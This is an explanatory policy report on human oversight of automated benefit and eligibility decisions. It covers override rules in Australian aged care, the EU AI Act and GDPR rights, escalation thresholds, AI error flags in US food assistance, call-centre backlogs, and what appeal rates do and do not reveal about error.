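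Officials can also fail to correct an unfair system. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

These findings are a good reason to monitor overrides, but they do not support a general ban. An agency can compare how often officials grant overrides to different groups of people with similar needs, as it would with selective holds. It should make the same comparison for the algorithm's results, because it is responsible for any bias in the tool even if it bans overrides.

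### Budgets and equal treatment

Overrides in Australia would probably raise spending. The Senate bill would allow them where the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, so nearly all of them would raise one or both. Families are also far more likely to complain about too little care than too much.

The cost of overrides would depend on how often officials use them. Suppose the department makes 200,000 funding decisions a year and each one-level increase in funding costs an extra A$10,000 per person. If assessors raise 3% of decisions by one level, the cost is A$60 million a year. If they raise 30%, it is A$600 million, and either the assessors are too generous or the algorithm sets funding too low. A second assessment of a random sample would help the department tell which. The department could also require a senior clinician's approval for large increases, or for any increase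 once overrides pass an agreed share of cases.

The A$4 billion in unspent funds is weaker evidence of generous budgets than it seems. Some people may have received more than they needed, but others may have been unable to find a care worker or may have saved part of their budget for an emergency. Refusing an override can also cost money later if someone who gets too little help at home has to move into residential care.

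Equal treatment is a better argument against overrides than the budget. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says its method ensures that people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding. If Joan gets level 5 because her assessor felt sorry for her, it is unfair to a neighbour with the same answers and a stricter assessor.

People with the same answers do not always have the same needs. A form cannot cover everything, and an assessor may know something important that it leaves out. Giving both women level 3 treats their answers equally but leaves Joan with less help than she needs. The fair course is to give Joan level 5 for a reason that would also apply to anyone else in her position, and to record that reason.

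The department can then use the written reasons to improve the rules. If fifty assessors override the result for people with the same disease, the department should correct the problem for everyone who has it. It did something like this in June 2026, when the government announced a special priority route for people with motor neurone disease, which can destroy muscle function quickly. The tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The new route helps people whose families never complained, which individual overrides would not. If assessors had been able to override the priority result from the start, their reasons might have revealed the problem months earlier.

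### Pressure to accept the result

Officials may have the legal power to override a result and still rarely use it. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each giving access to different kinds of help. Job-centre clerks could change the profile, but Niklas (2019) reports in *Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from supervisors or believed the computer was objective. These explanations make it unlikely that the rate was low because the profiles were nearly always right.

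Australia's rules put pressure on assessors even where they still allow an override. The software prompts assessors for a reason when they depart from the result, but there is no sign that it does so when they accept it. The department also told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts. It had some reason to do so, since it believed that most overrides were now unlawful, and it promised a "supportive and educational approach". Even so, an organisation that depends on a government contract may discourage its staff from overriding results at all.

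Written reasons for overrides are still worth having. A department can reduce the pressure on assessors to accept the computer's result by keeping these reasons short and by also asking for them in a random sample of accepted results. Supervisors should also review cases in which an assessor accepted a result that later proved wrong. If they investigate only overrides, an assessor's safest choice is always to agree with the computer.

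Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks the problem is more fundamental than office pressure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these systems. The policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but the research mostly does not show that people can. They can also do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor system and then blame the front-line worker when it goes wrong.

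Green would first require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This standard is demanding, but the Australian department had reason to apply something close to it. Its own consultants had declined to say whether the system was good enough to operate without a human decision-maker, and HelloCare reports that officials told the Senate that nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before launch.

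Green's critique does not justify the Australian ban. If people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, an agency has more reason to test the algorithm, and removing the override does not make the algorithm more accurate. The critique does imply that restoring the override, as the Ombudsman recommends, would not be enough to make a poor tool acceptable. Assessors who would reject an absurd result might still accept a plausible level 3 that should be level 4. HelloCare describes a case in which the tool rated a woman with vascular dementia, who needed round-the-clock care, as having no impairment. Most assessors would recognise that as wrong, and an override would have let them correct it.

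### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a version of this power to override for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

Under the article, an overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in a particular situation, or decide not to use the system there. The overseer must separately be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A system that only let Lorna Pike's supervisor halt the whole run would therefore appear to fall short, although the article requires these powers only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate".

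Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiment with AI-trained doctors shows that awareness is a modest safeguard. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency that kept an override button but told its overseers never to use it would have trouble showing that they had that authority.

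These duties may not apply to many eligibility systems, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city that uses such a rule engine to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. In its own register, the city labels the system high-risk and leaves the final decision to the caseworker, whatever the Act may require. Australia is outside the EU, but its tool would be hard to classify because it combines written rules with equations fitted to data. Joan would have the same need for an override whether or not the software counted as AI under the Act.

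The EU passed the Act in 2024 and set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for benefits systems and other uses on the same list, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original Act also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless the design of those systems changes significantly.

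## Escalating single cases to a person

An official can override a result only if the case reaches them. Australia's home care assessors meet or phone every applicant, but many other systems decide most cases without human review. Lorna Pike's claim therefore needs a *trigger*, a condition for sending it to a person.

### What sends a case to a person

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
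| Fixed rule | A form is incomplete or reports a change | A wrong answer on a complete form |
| Conflicting data | Two records show different wages | Records that contain the same error |
| Low confidence | The software puts its chance of being right at 70% | Mistakes the software is confident about |
| High stakes | The result would end someone's only income | Small losses that affect many people |
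| A caseworker's doubt | A clerk hears that the hotel's wage report is faulty | Cases that no clerk sees |
| A claimant's request | Pike says she never worked at the hotel | People who don't know they can ask |

An agency can use several triggers together, and any one of them should be enough to send a case to a person. If Pike says she never worked at the hotel, a high confidence score for the software's wage match should not cancel her request for review.

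Fixed triggers are common in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the programme, describes several. Households send the state a periodic report between renewals. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes the report if nothing has changed, and creates a task for a caseworker if the report is incomplete or shows a change. In Georgia, software prepares some renewals from documents that people submit online and flags anything that differs from the state's records, and a caseworker then reviews the case.

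Fixed triggers are easy to test because anyone can work out in advance which reports staff should receive, but they depend heavily on what the household reports. A family that forgets to mention a new job sends in a complete report with no changes, and the software processes it.

A 2012 handbook from the US Department of Labor has a broader test for unemployment insurance. According to Ho and colleagues, it permits automated decisions, which some states use for certain issues, only where the facts lead to a single conclusion. Otherwise, an adjudicator must step in. Ho and colleagues think this limit would be very difficult to enforce. Pike's case shows one reason, since the hotel's record seems to allow only one conclusion until she disputes it. An agency that applied the test before hearing from her would refuse her automatically.

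### Setting a confidence threshold

Software that produces a statistical estimate can also escalate the cases it is least sure about. The procedure is short:

1. The software proposes a result and estimates the probability that it is right.
2. It checks the other triggers. If any of them applies, the case goes to a person.
3. If none applies and the probability is at or above the threshold, the software issues the result. Otherwise the case goes to a person.
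4. Staff decide a random sample of the issued cases again without seeing the result. This shows whether results with a 95% estimate really are right about 95% of the time.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day and its software's estimates are accurate. If the software decided every claim, it would get 40 wrong:

| Software's estimate | Claims | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 40 | 14 |
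| 80% to 90% | 60 | 9 |
| 90% to 95% | 100 | 8 |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 6 |
| 99% or more | 600 | 3 |

Staff make mistakes too. If they get 5% of the claims they review wrong, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Claims for staff | Software's mistakes | Staff's mistakes | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| 90% | 100 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
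| 95% | 200 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 400 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Staff decide everything | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A threshold of 80% prevents twelve mistakes and requires forty reviews. Raising it from 90% to 95% requires another hundred reviews and prevents only three more mistakes. At 99%, the total number of mistakes goes up because staff are replacing results that were more reliable than their own. A real office would have to measure its staff's error rate separately for each group, since claims that are hard for the software may also be hard for people.

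The best threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Call the software's probability of being right *p*, the staff's error rate *e*, the harm from a wrong result *h*, and the cost of a review in staff time and delay *c*. A review is worthwhile if

(1 − *p* − *e*) × *h* > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*h*.

If a mistake does £600 of harm and a review costs £30, the threshold should be 1 − 30/600 − 0.05, or 90%. If a mistake would cost someone £3,000, the threshold rises to 94%. An agency can therefore set a higher threshold for terminations than for small payments, instead of treating high stakes as a separate trigger.

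A confidence threshold won't catch an error if nothing in the data suggests it. The hotel's report gives Pike's Social Security number and a current wage, so the software could assign a 99% probability that she has a job. It would assign the same probability to the other thirty-nine people in the report. Systems that only apply fixed rules usually produce no such estimate and need other triggers for escalation.

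### Letting the system grant but not refuse

Some agencies escalate cases based on the outcome rather than the software's confidence. The system may grant a claim, but a person must make every refusal. Social Security Scotland, the Scottish Government's benefits agency, states that it uses automated decision-making only when the outcome favours the claimant.

A computer checks each application for Scottish Child Payment, which goes to low-income families, against the award criteria. If the family meets them, the computer makes the award. Otherwise, a caseworker assesses the case manually. Carer Support Payment and two winter heating payments follow the same rule. The agency also uses it to move people from the UK government's disability benefits to the Scottish replacements. If a person's details match, the computer makes the new award. If not, a caseworker handles the transfer.

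Sending every proposed refusal to a person is equivalent to setting the threshold for refusals so high that none can pass it. The workload depends on how many claims the system would refuse. An office with 1,000 claims a day would have to review 100 if the system proposed to refuse 10% of them, and 400 if it proposed to refuse 40%. The rule creates little work for a benefit that nearly every applicant qualifies for, but a lot for one with many ineligible applicants.

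Escalating single cases to a person does not protect people whose cases the system never considers. Scotland automatically pays two of its Best Start Grants, for children starting nursery and school, to families who already receive Scottish Child Payment and meet the other criteria. If a family does not receive that payment, neither the system nor a caseworker considers the case. The parents have to apply, so those who have never heard of the grants go without them, even though nobody has refused them.

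An award can also be a partial refusal. If the system pays Owen Price £900 when he claimed £1,000, it has refused £100 of his claim. An agency that wants a person involved in every refusal has to escalate awards that are lower than the claim, as well as proposals to reduce or stop a payment.

The main objection is that wrong grants go out without review. Claimants may later have to repay the money, and criminals can exploit a system that pays whenever the form looks right. For this reason, the rule would have been a poor fit for California's pandemic unemployment claims. The risk is much smaller when the agency already knows the family and can check its income against reliable records. An agency can still review a random sample of grants and escalate any with a specific warning sign.

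### Ranking people for aid without rejecting anyone

In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, where there is rarely enough money for everyone in need. The software ranks households and "may build a queue for human review", but it may not reject anyone. A person sets the ranking weights, can ask why a household ranks where it does, and can veto the result.

The main difference from Scotland is the fixed budget. A Scottish family that meets the criteria receives the payment however many others apply. If an aid agency has money for 300 of 1,000 households, and its staff work down a ranked list until the money runs out, the household in 900th place gets nothing. Its rank alone determines this, since the software did not reject it and no person considered it.

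A ban on automatic rejection therefore protects people less when funds are limited, and the accuracy of the ranking matters more. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest rural households and missed 53% of those it meant to reach. To catch such mistakes, an agency could reserve some reviews for households chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking.

Nowak's system has not yet learned from real data. In tests on an invented population whose preferences Nowak had fixed in advance, its planner achieved 99.4% of the best possible result. This shows that the software can recover an answer built into the data, but not that it would rank real families well.

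### Reviewers who see only probable refusals

When software grants the easy claims, staff see only the ones it would refuse. Suppose it sends them 300 claims a day, and 270 of the claimants are ineligible. A caseworker who refuses everyone will be right 90% of the time and may start to assume that each new claim should be refused, in which case the 30 eligible claimants would gain nothing from having a person review their claims.

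Cigna's system could pay matching claims automatically, and its doctors saw only the mismatches. A doctor formally made every refusal, but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Caseworkers who never see the claims that the software grants can't compare them with the claims they review, so they may not notice that the software accepts a certain kind of payslip from one employer and rejects the same kind from another.

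One remedy is to mix in some claims that the software would have granted and hide its proposals until the caseworker has reached a view. If the office adds 60 of these to the 300, about 90 of the 360 people should receive the benefit, or 25% instead of 10%. This takes 20% more reviews. It also helps the office check caseworkers' judgment, because a caseworker who refuses many of the 60 is probably refusing too readily. The agency would need to measure whether the mixed queue led to fewer wrong refusals, since the general evidence on people correcting algorithms is uneven.

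### When cases arrive faster than staff can clear them

Careful review takes time, and an agency can escalate more cases than its staff can handle. If 120 cases arrive each day and staff clear 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day. The wait for a new case is roughly the backlog divided by the number that staff clear in a day:

| Working days | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 cases | 6 working days |
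| 100 | 2,000 cases | 20 working days |
| 250 | 5,000 cases | 50 working days |

Escalation has then become an unannounced hold, and Pike has no refusal to appeal. The agency's records may still look good, because it has not automatically refused anyone and its staff read every file they reach.

Hiring enough people to clear 120 cases a day would only stop the backlog growing. To remove a backlog of 600 in 60 working days, staff would have to clear 130 a day. The office could also lower its confidence threshold. In the earlier example, lowering it from 95% to 90% halves the number of escalated claims and causes three more mistakes a day. That may be better than making thousands of people wait, but senior officials should make the choice openly. An agency that has promised a person will make every refusal does not have this option.

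US agencies have long been short of staff for this work. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 Alaska processed only 39% of food assistance applications within the required thirty days. It had 142 staff deciding applications and needed nearly 200 to clear its backlog.

### Missouri's call centres

*Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal case decided in 2024, shows how a queue can lead to denials. Missouri required people applying for food assistance to phone for an interview and denied their applications if they did not complete one within thirty days. Many could not get through, and one plaintiff called ten times in three days. Nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons, such as missing an interview. The judge found that the state had violated due process.

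*Due Process on Hold*, by Daw, Pache and Zhou, uses records from the case to estimate how many staff Missouri would have needed. The data are daily figures from four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. Centre 2 had 52 staff and received about 2,900 calls a day, each taking 22 minutes to handle. In a nine-hour day, 52 people can answer about 1,280 calls of that length, less than half of those received. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours.

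A standard formula for staffing call centres, Erlang-A, assumes that people who hang up never call again. That may be true of someone shopping for insurance, but people who need food assistance usually try again. The researchers built a model that includes them:

change in the queue = new applicants + people renewing + people calling back − people who hang up − calls that staff complete

Some callers who hang up try again within hours, some days later, and others never call back. A completed call can also lead to another, for example if the caller has to find a payslip. People who get the benefit must phone again after six months to renew it.

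The researchers compared how many staff each method would require to bring the average wait below one minute:

| Centre | Actual staff | Average wait | Staff needed, counting repeat calls | Staff needed, standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 4.4 minutes | 52 | 13 |
| 2 | 52 | 38.8 minutes | 194 | 125 |
| 3 | 72 | 45.5 minutes | 217 | 203 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.8 minutes | 58 | 58 |

The standard formula falls well short at centre 2 and makes little difference at centres 3 and 4. It does worst at centre 1, where it gives a figure of 13 staff, although even 32.5 could not keep the wait under a minute. Repeat calls may not fully explain that result, because some of Missouri's centres also handled other programmes.

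The equations also imply that when a centre is overloaded and its queue has settled at a steady length, the number of people who give up for good each day equals the number of new applicants minus the number of new people that staff can enrol. Calling back does not change either figure. A repeat caller may get through, but only by taking time that staff would have spent on someone else, and repeat calls make everyone wait longer. Advising applicants to keep trying would therefore help some of them and harm others.

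The agency can reduce the total number of people who give up by hiring more staff, shortening calls, settling more cases in one call or asking people to renew less often. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. According to the model, it could reach that target with no new staff by cutting call length by 75% or by having people renew yearly. With 50 more staff, halving call length would be enough.

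These estimates are rough. The records do not identify repeat callers, so the researchers tried a range of plausible repeat-call rates and chose the number of new applicants that best matched the recorded waits. The model's waits for callers who got through to centre 2 were still off by an average of 27 minutes. The results for combined changes come only from that centre. A 75% cut would shorten a 22-minute call to less than six minutes, which seems unrealistic for an eligibility interview. Yearly renewals look more practical, but they may need a change in federal policy and could leave changes in people's income undetected for longer.

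### AI flags in food assistance

Undetected changes are about to become expensive for states. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that several states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies. It helps staff go through a case line by line before the state pays, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, describes similar tools elsewhere:

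| State | Tool | Reported cost or results |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Checks cases before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months, with $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | Gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can start with the likeliest | Cost about $1 million; helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months |
| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada's | Cost nearly $900,000; fully operational by early 2027 |
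| Florida | Machine learning to reduce errors | Lawmakers have approved $4 million |

In Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia, officials say a caseworker checks each flagged case and makes the decision. This improves on Michigan's old fraud system for unemployment insurance, where most accusations took effect without human review. But a flag can still harm an eligible family. The caseworker may delay the first payment or ask for another document, and the family may lose the benefit if it cannot supply the document in time. Nevada says its tool has not caused any wrongful denials or delays.

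The $150,000 in potential errors that MiCARA has flagged comes to less than $9 per review. The tool may be worth more than that, since an uncorrected mistake can recur every month. But Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that has nothing wrong with it, so nobody can tell how much work and delay it creates. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), advocates said there is little evidence of safeguards around such systems.

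Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo, a state needs federal approval before it uses AI, or other software that flags cases for extra review. The state must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme, how the state will monitor the tool's accuracy, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions if someone appeals.

### Penalties for payment errors

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe $200 million at 10%, so a $1 million tool looks cheap if it has even a small chance of lowering the error rate.

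The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, reports that nine states had rates low enough to avoid paying when the charges begin, while the others have another year to improve. Congress delayed the charges by up to two years for states with particularly high rates, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*.

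The error rate measures benefits that were too high or too low, mostly because of mistakes rather than fraud. It excludes wrongful denials, which the government measures separately. The government found that 45% of denials were improper in 2023. A state could therefore lose money for paying a family $100 a month too little, but not for wrongly denying the family's claim.

This gives caseworkers a reason to deny flagged cases. If a family's income is uncertain, approving the claim risks a payment error, while denying it for a missing document does not. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports the group's concern about incentives to deny benefits in error. The ACLU of Michigan (2026) has also requested the state's records on the tool, and says officials appear to have acknowledged that the new law prompted its use.

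There is no direct evidence yet that AI flags have increased wrongful denials. ProPublica reported in April 2026 that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's participants, had lost SNAP since the previous July. An underfunded agency was applying several changes in the law during that time, so the figure doesn't show whether AI contributed. These conditions make it risky to send Arizona caseworkers thousands of extra flags.

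States could make the effect of the tools much clearer by publishing how many flags uncovered an overpayment, an underpayment or no error, and how many flagged applicants they denied. They could then have a second caseworker recheck a sample of those denials.

### Who may decide an escalated case

In US food assistance and unemployment insurance, escalated cases have usually had to go to a *merit* employee, a public employee whom the state hires for ability and protects from political pressure. Congress imposed this requirement on state unemployment offices in 1939, after complaints that political appointees were incompetent and that payments were weeks late. It added a version for food assistance in 1977.

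In SNAP, the rule covers *certification*, the work of deciding who qualifies. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service says this includes interviewing applicants, setting benefit levels and making changes that may affect eligibility. Contractors and volunteers may give out information, screen applications and help people gather documents.

The rule is less clear about software. Ho and colleagues describe a federally commissioned study that concluded a merit employee must make the final decision in every SNAP case, although the regulation does not use the words "final decision". Under the federal memo on automation, however, software may process a report without a worker if the report shows no changes. The memo also lists a Texas program that compares SNAP records with two sets of death records. If the program finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it automatically sends a notice that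 the state intends to end or reduce the benefits.

Unlike Scotland, Texas has automated an unfavourable step. The limits make this safer than acting on a loose match, and a household of one has no other members who could lose food assistance. But if both records wrongly list someone as dead, that person has to notice the letter and respond, and a caseworker may not have looked at the case first.

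The guidance on unemployment insurance is also contradictory. In 2021 the Department of Labor told states that merit employees must analyse the facts and decide eligibility, and that automated systems may not make findings of fraud or overpayment. Its earlier handbook accepted automated decisions where only one conclusion was possible.

The federal government is now reconsidering whether the person who handles an escalated case has to be a state employee. The Office of Personnel Management's (OPM's) *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) says states may choose their own staffing methods, including contractors, unless another law or regulation requires a specific one, but must still certify that they have a merit system. SNAP has its own staffing law, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) says the agency is reviewing how that law fits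 with OPM's position. In the meantime, states may apply to test the use of other staff in certification work.

The best argument for allowing contractors is that they add capacity. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% in a year. A trained contractor with half an hour for Pike's file might serve her better than a state employee with three minutes.

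The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has seen systemic failures when states used private contractors for parts of certification. Independence also matters more when a state can save money by refusing people. A contractor who hopes to renew a contract may find it harder than a protected employee to approve a doubtful claim. States that test contractors should compare how often contractors and employees refuse eligible people, because the payment error rate does not count these refusals.

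## Contesting a decision made in bulk

If nobody escalates Lorna Pike's case, she has to challenge the refusal herself. Suppose the supervisor approved the night's 6,000 results with one click, and Pike gets a letter telling her only that she does not qualify. She can appeal, but she has nothing to argue against because no official recorded a reason for refusing her in particular.

### Narrow and broad definitions of contestability

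Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information must be compelling enough to show a serious possibility of error and start a review, but it need not be enough for the challenge to succeed.

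They contrast this with a broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability protects people against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust" automated decisions by ensuring that a human can intervene, as part of a procedure that connects the people affected with those who control the system.

Pike's letter fails the narrow test, but it would pass if it added, "Our records show that you work for the Harbour Hotel." Pike could then reply that she has never worked there. That would be enough reason to review the decision, though she might need a letter from the hotel to win.

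Under the broad definition, what happens when Pike complains matters more than the wording of the letter. If she can phone an official who can reopen her claim, a human can intervene, but that official may look at the same wage record and confirm the refusal. The narrow definition has the opposite weakness, because the better letter would satisfy it even if the agency never answered appeals. Huang and Grote acknowledge that information is only a basis for a challenge, whose success also depends on things like legal safeguards. Pike needs both the information and an official who can reopen her claim.

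The definitions also differ on whether a challenge can extend to the whole system. Huang and Grote treat whether a system should be used at all as a separate question, which they call justification. To justify a system, the agency has to show that the system is reliable, whereas someone contesting a single decision has to find the error in it. This division is sensible when errors are individual, but when forty refusals rest on one faulty report, forty people have to find the same mistake separately, although the agency could find it once. The broad definition suits bulk decisions better in this respect, but it is so loose that an agency could claim to meet it with almost any complaints process.

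### Explaining what would have changed the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have led to a different result, such as "You would have qualified if you had no current employer." This would help Pike a great deal because it identifies the fact that was wrong. It works so well because the system applied a fixed rule and she failed only one condition.

If the system had used a statistical score, several explanations could be true at once. For example, Pike might also have passed if her past earnings had been $3,000 higher. She could not guess from that explanation that the agency thinks she works in a hotel. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. They also warn, citing Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, that an organisation could pick the explanations that suit its own interests.

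The agency could not realistically supply every explanation either. A claim with only ten facts has 1,023 combinations of facts that might have been different. A list of the ten facts would fit on one page, and Pike would spot the hotel immediately.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right in *Beyond Explanation*. Pike could remove the hotel's wages, rerun her claim and see the refusal change to an approval. That would prove the record decided her case, but not that it was wrong. She would also need to know about the record before she could try removing it.

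### What a challenge to one decision needs

| Requirement | What Pike needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that reaches her in time to reply | The agency posts a message to an online account she no longer uses |
| The facts used | The hotel's wage record and its date | The letter cites only a section of the law |
| Reasons | "You have a current employer" | "You do not qualify" |
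| A reviewer who can change the result | An official who can disregard the record | The reviewer must rely on the same data or formula |
| A remedy in time | Payment before her rent is due | She wins a year later |

An agency that recorded no individual reasons can sometimes reconstruct them. If the rules are fixed and it kept a copy of that night's data, it can rerun Pike's claim and see which condition she failed. If it has only the updated data, the rerun may give a different answer and leave the original refusal unexplained. It is much safer to store the failed rule and the record behind it whenever the software proposes a refusal. This takes little extra work, since the software has both at that moment.

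Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access to evidence won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for those with no access. Stewart warns that this difference probably reflects which disputes reach court, so it does not show that access causes success.

Another problem is that, in borderline cases, Stewart coded people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. Challengers with vague arguments would therefore tend to fall into the group without access. The simpler reason for giving Pike the evidence is that she cannot dispute a wage record she does not know about.

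### Rights to human intervention and explanation

European and British law give people some of what the table lists. These are individual rights, and they apply only to certain kinds of decision or system.

| Law | What makes it apply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 2018 |
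| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | Apparently in force since August 2026, but hard to rely on |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits automated eligibility decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on an authorising law instead. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them, so a claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on national legislation.

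Batch approval may not take a decision outside Article 22. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. If Pike's refusal had happened in the EU, the supervisor's single click for 6,000 people would probably fail that test.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A contractor that supplies fraud scores to a benefits agency could likewise be making automated decisions if staff nearly always follow the scores.

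In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used their personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula did not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. That is a counterfactual explanation, so Huang and Grote's doubts about finding data errors apply to it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

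Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make most significant decisions automatically if it tells the person about the decision, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so they would affect a disability benefit more than Child Benefit.

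Much will depend on what counts as meaningful human involvement. If an agency argued that staff made each decision, as HMRC did about Child Benefit, it would now have to explain what those staff considered besides the computer's match.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. A person who considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not give them a new decision. Like the Act's oversight duties, the article may not cover software that only follows written rules.

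The date from which people can use Article 86 is uncertain. The EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, including the human oversight duties in Article 14. For benefits systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027.

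Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But the delayed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk until those rules apply, and that nobody can demand an explanation before then.

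None of these articles requires an agency to reopen other people's cases when one person succeeds.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Agencies and their critics both use appeal results as evidence of how accurate a system is. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

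It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all the denials were wrong. Two invented offices, each with 10,000 refusals, show why this does not follow:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 (5%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal and win | 160 | 160 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal and lose | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate on appeal | 80% | 80% |

Office B makes ten times as many mistakes as office A, but their appeal figures are identical. In office A, 32% of wrongly refused people appealed, perhaps because its letters explained the facts. In office B, only 3.2% did.

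Appeal outcomes alone give only a very wide range for the error rate. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, or about 9% of all the denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of the millions of unappealed denials were wrong. The share could even be below 9%, because an insurer may reverse a reasonable decision after a doctor sends new evidence, or because fighting the appeal would cost more than the treatment.

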